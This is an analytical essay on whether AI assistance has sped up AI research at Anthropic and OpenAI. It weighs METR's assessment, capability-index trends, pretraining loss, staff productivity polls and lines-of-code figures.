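METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the closest anyone has come to checking. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

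The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that, based only on released models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress.

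METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that using AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very unsure of that figure. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI has made its progress about two thirds faster. That would be far larger than the 1.8% gain in output per hour that finance executives reported for 2025, but the pace of research is a different quantity from output per hour, and a company can also increase it by hiring.

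The bigger problem is that the index combines evaluation scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. If targeted training has inflated scores, it could also have inflated their acceleration. AI agents are well suited to writing training tasks and graders in large numbers, so a developer that uses agents heavily could raise its scores faster without a matching rise in usefulness.

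Some evidence points the other way. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from every developer are included, and one of its two possible explanations is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR also had evidence besides the scores. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Readers can't check much of this because of the redactions.

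### A delayed effect of reinforcement learning?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong explains the timing differently. The writer points out that progress on the public index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that this was a speedup in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had produced a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI.

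This matters for the adoption explanation because a new training method would raise Anthropic's scores even if none of its staff used AI. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 but thinks AI's share has grown since.

If a one-time change in training method made scores rise faster, they should keep rising in a straight line at the new, steeper rate in 2027. If AI assistance is responsible, the line should keep bending upwards as the models improve, unless some other part of the research becomes a bottleneck.

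### Pretraining loss, which uses no evaluation tasks

Loss offers a check on whether recent progress is limited to evaluations, because a developer can't improve it by adding RL environments. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%. At a loss of 0.76, where OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems, that probability is about 47%.

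*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure can't be compared with METR's twofold one, because they cover different companies and use scales with different units, but both point in the same direction. OpenAI's base models have been improving faster on a measure unrelated to practising for tests, so targeted RL can't explain all of the progress in 2026.

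Loss also has weaknesses as a measure. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, which may have distorted the earlier trend. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and the change in tokens came too early to cause a bend in 2026. A developer could also lower this particular loss by pretraining on more code. Kaplan warns that loss would be easy to manipulate if it became a basis for limits on AI development, according to IT之家.

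More importantly for adoption, a model can improve without AI having helped to build it. In a footnote to its figures, OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), similarly writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the base model of early 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Several delayed improvements arriving together would produce a sharp bend even if nobody at OpenAI had used AI. The loss figures therefore support METR's finding that progress has sped up, but add little evidence that AI use was the cause.

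### From faster staff to faster research

Anthropic's employees report much larger productivity gains than the company as a whole seems to have made. In informal polls, staff who used its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because individual speedups don't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

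The two figures could still both be roughly right. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, they would finish the whole job twice as fast. Even at the company with perhaps the lowest barriers anywhere, most of the individual gain would be lost because AI doesn't speed up the rest of the work.

Counting lines of code is less subjective than polling people, but the results are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that the increase still implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, and estimates 2.3 to 2.7 times even if AI speeds up unimportant code more than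 important code.

In a simplified version of that kind of calculation, a researcher's output rises by a third of a percent for every 1% increase in useful code. Eight times as much code then doubles her output, since the cube root of eight is two. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same work, she has only four times as much useful code, and her output rises by 59%. Kwa names verbosity as one reason the true gain may be smaller. Researchers may also be writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before, or writing it because they enjoy working with AI. Anthropic's internal data could resolve some of this uncertainty.

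Writing code faster speeds up research only to a limited extent if people still have to decide what to try. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting staff, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

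### Why AI research may be a special case

If the gains at Anthropic are roughly as large as METR estimates, a firm can benefit greatly from AI within a year or two of starting to use it seriously, whereas factories took decades to benefit greatly from electric motors. That would support the view that slow adoption causes some of the lag elsewhere.

The same polls suggest that better models still matter even where adoption is easy. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the gain with the newest internal model as with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Their enthusiasm for AI was presumably the same both times, and the company can't have reorganised much that quickly. If the polls are at all reliable, most of the difference came from the model, and an ordinary firm that adopts AI tomorrow can't get the same gains because it can't buy that model.

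AI is also unusually well suited to doing AI research. Much of the work is programming, and researchers can often run an experiment and see within hours whether a number went up or down. A failed experiment wastes computing time but doesn't harm a patient or lose a court case. Researchers are paid enough that even an expensive agent can be worth running all day. Developers also have a strong reason to train their models on the work they do themselves, so AI research may be the job most similar to what the models are trained on.

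Large gains at AI companies would not distinguish Sutskever's explanation from adoption lag, because both predict them. Adoption lag predicts them because barriers to adoption are low at these companies, and Sutskever's explanation does because the training is aimed at their work. Epoch AI got a much less favorable result in its own office, where the barriers are also low but the work is more varied.

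AI companies also employ lawyers, recruiters, accountants and event planners, who have the same models as the researchers and the same encouragement to use them. If their work has sped up nearly as much as the researchers' has, other firms' slowness to use the models probably explains a large part of the lag. If only the research teams have sped up, the models are the more likely problem. Anthropic already surveys its staff about this by team, though it would need something better than a quick poll to be sure.
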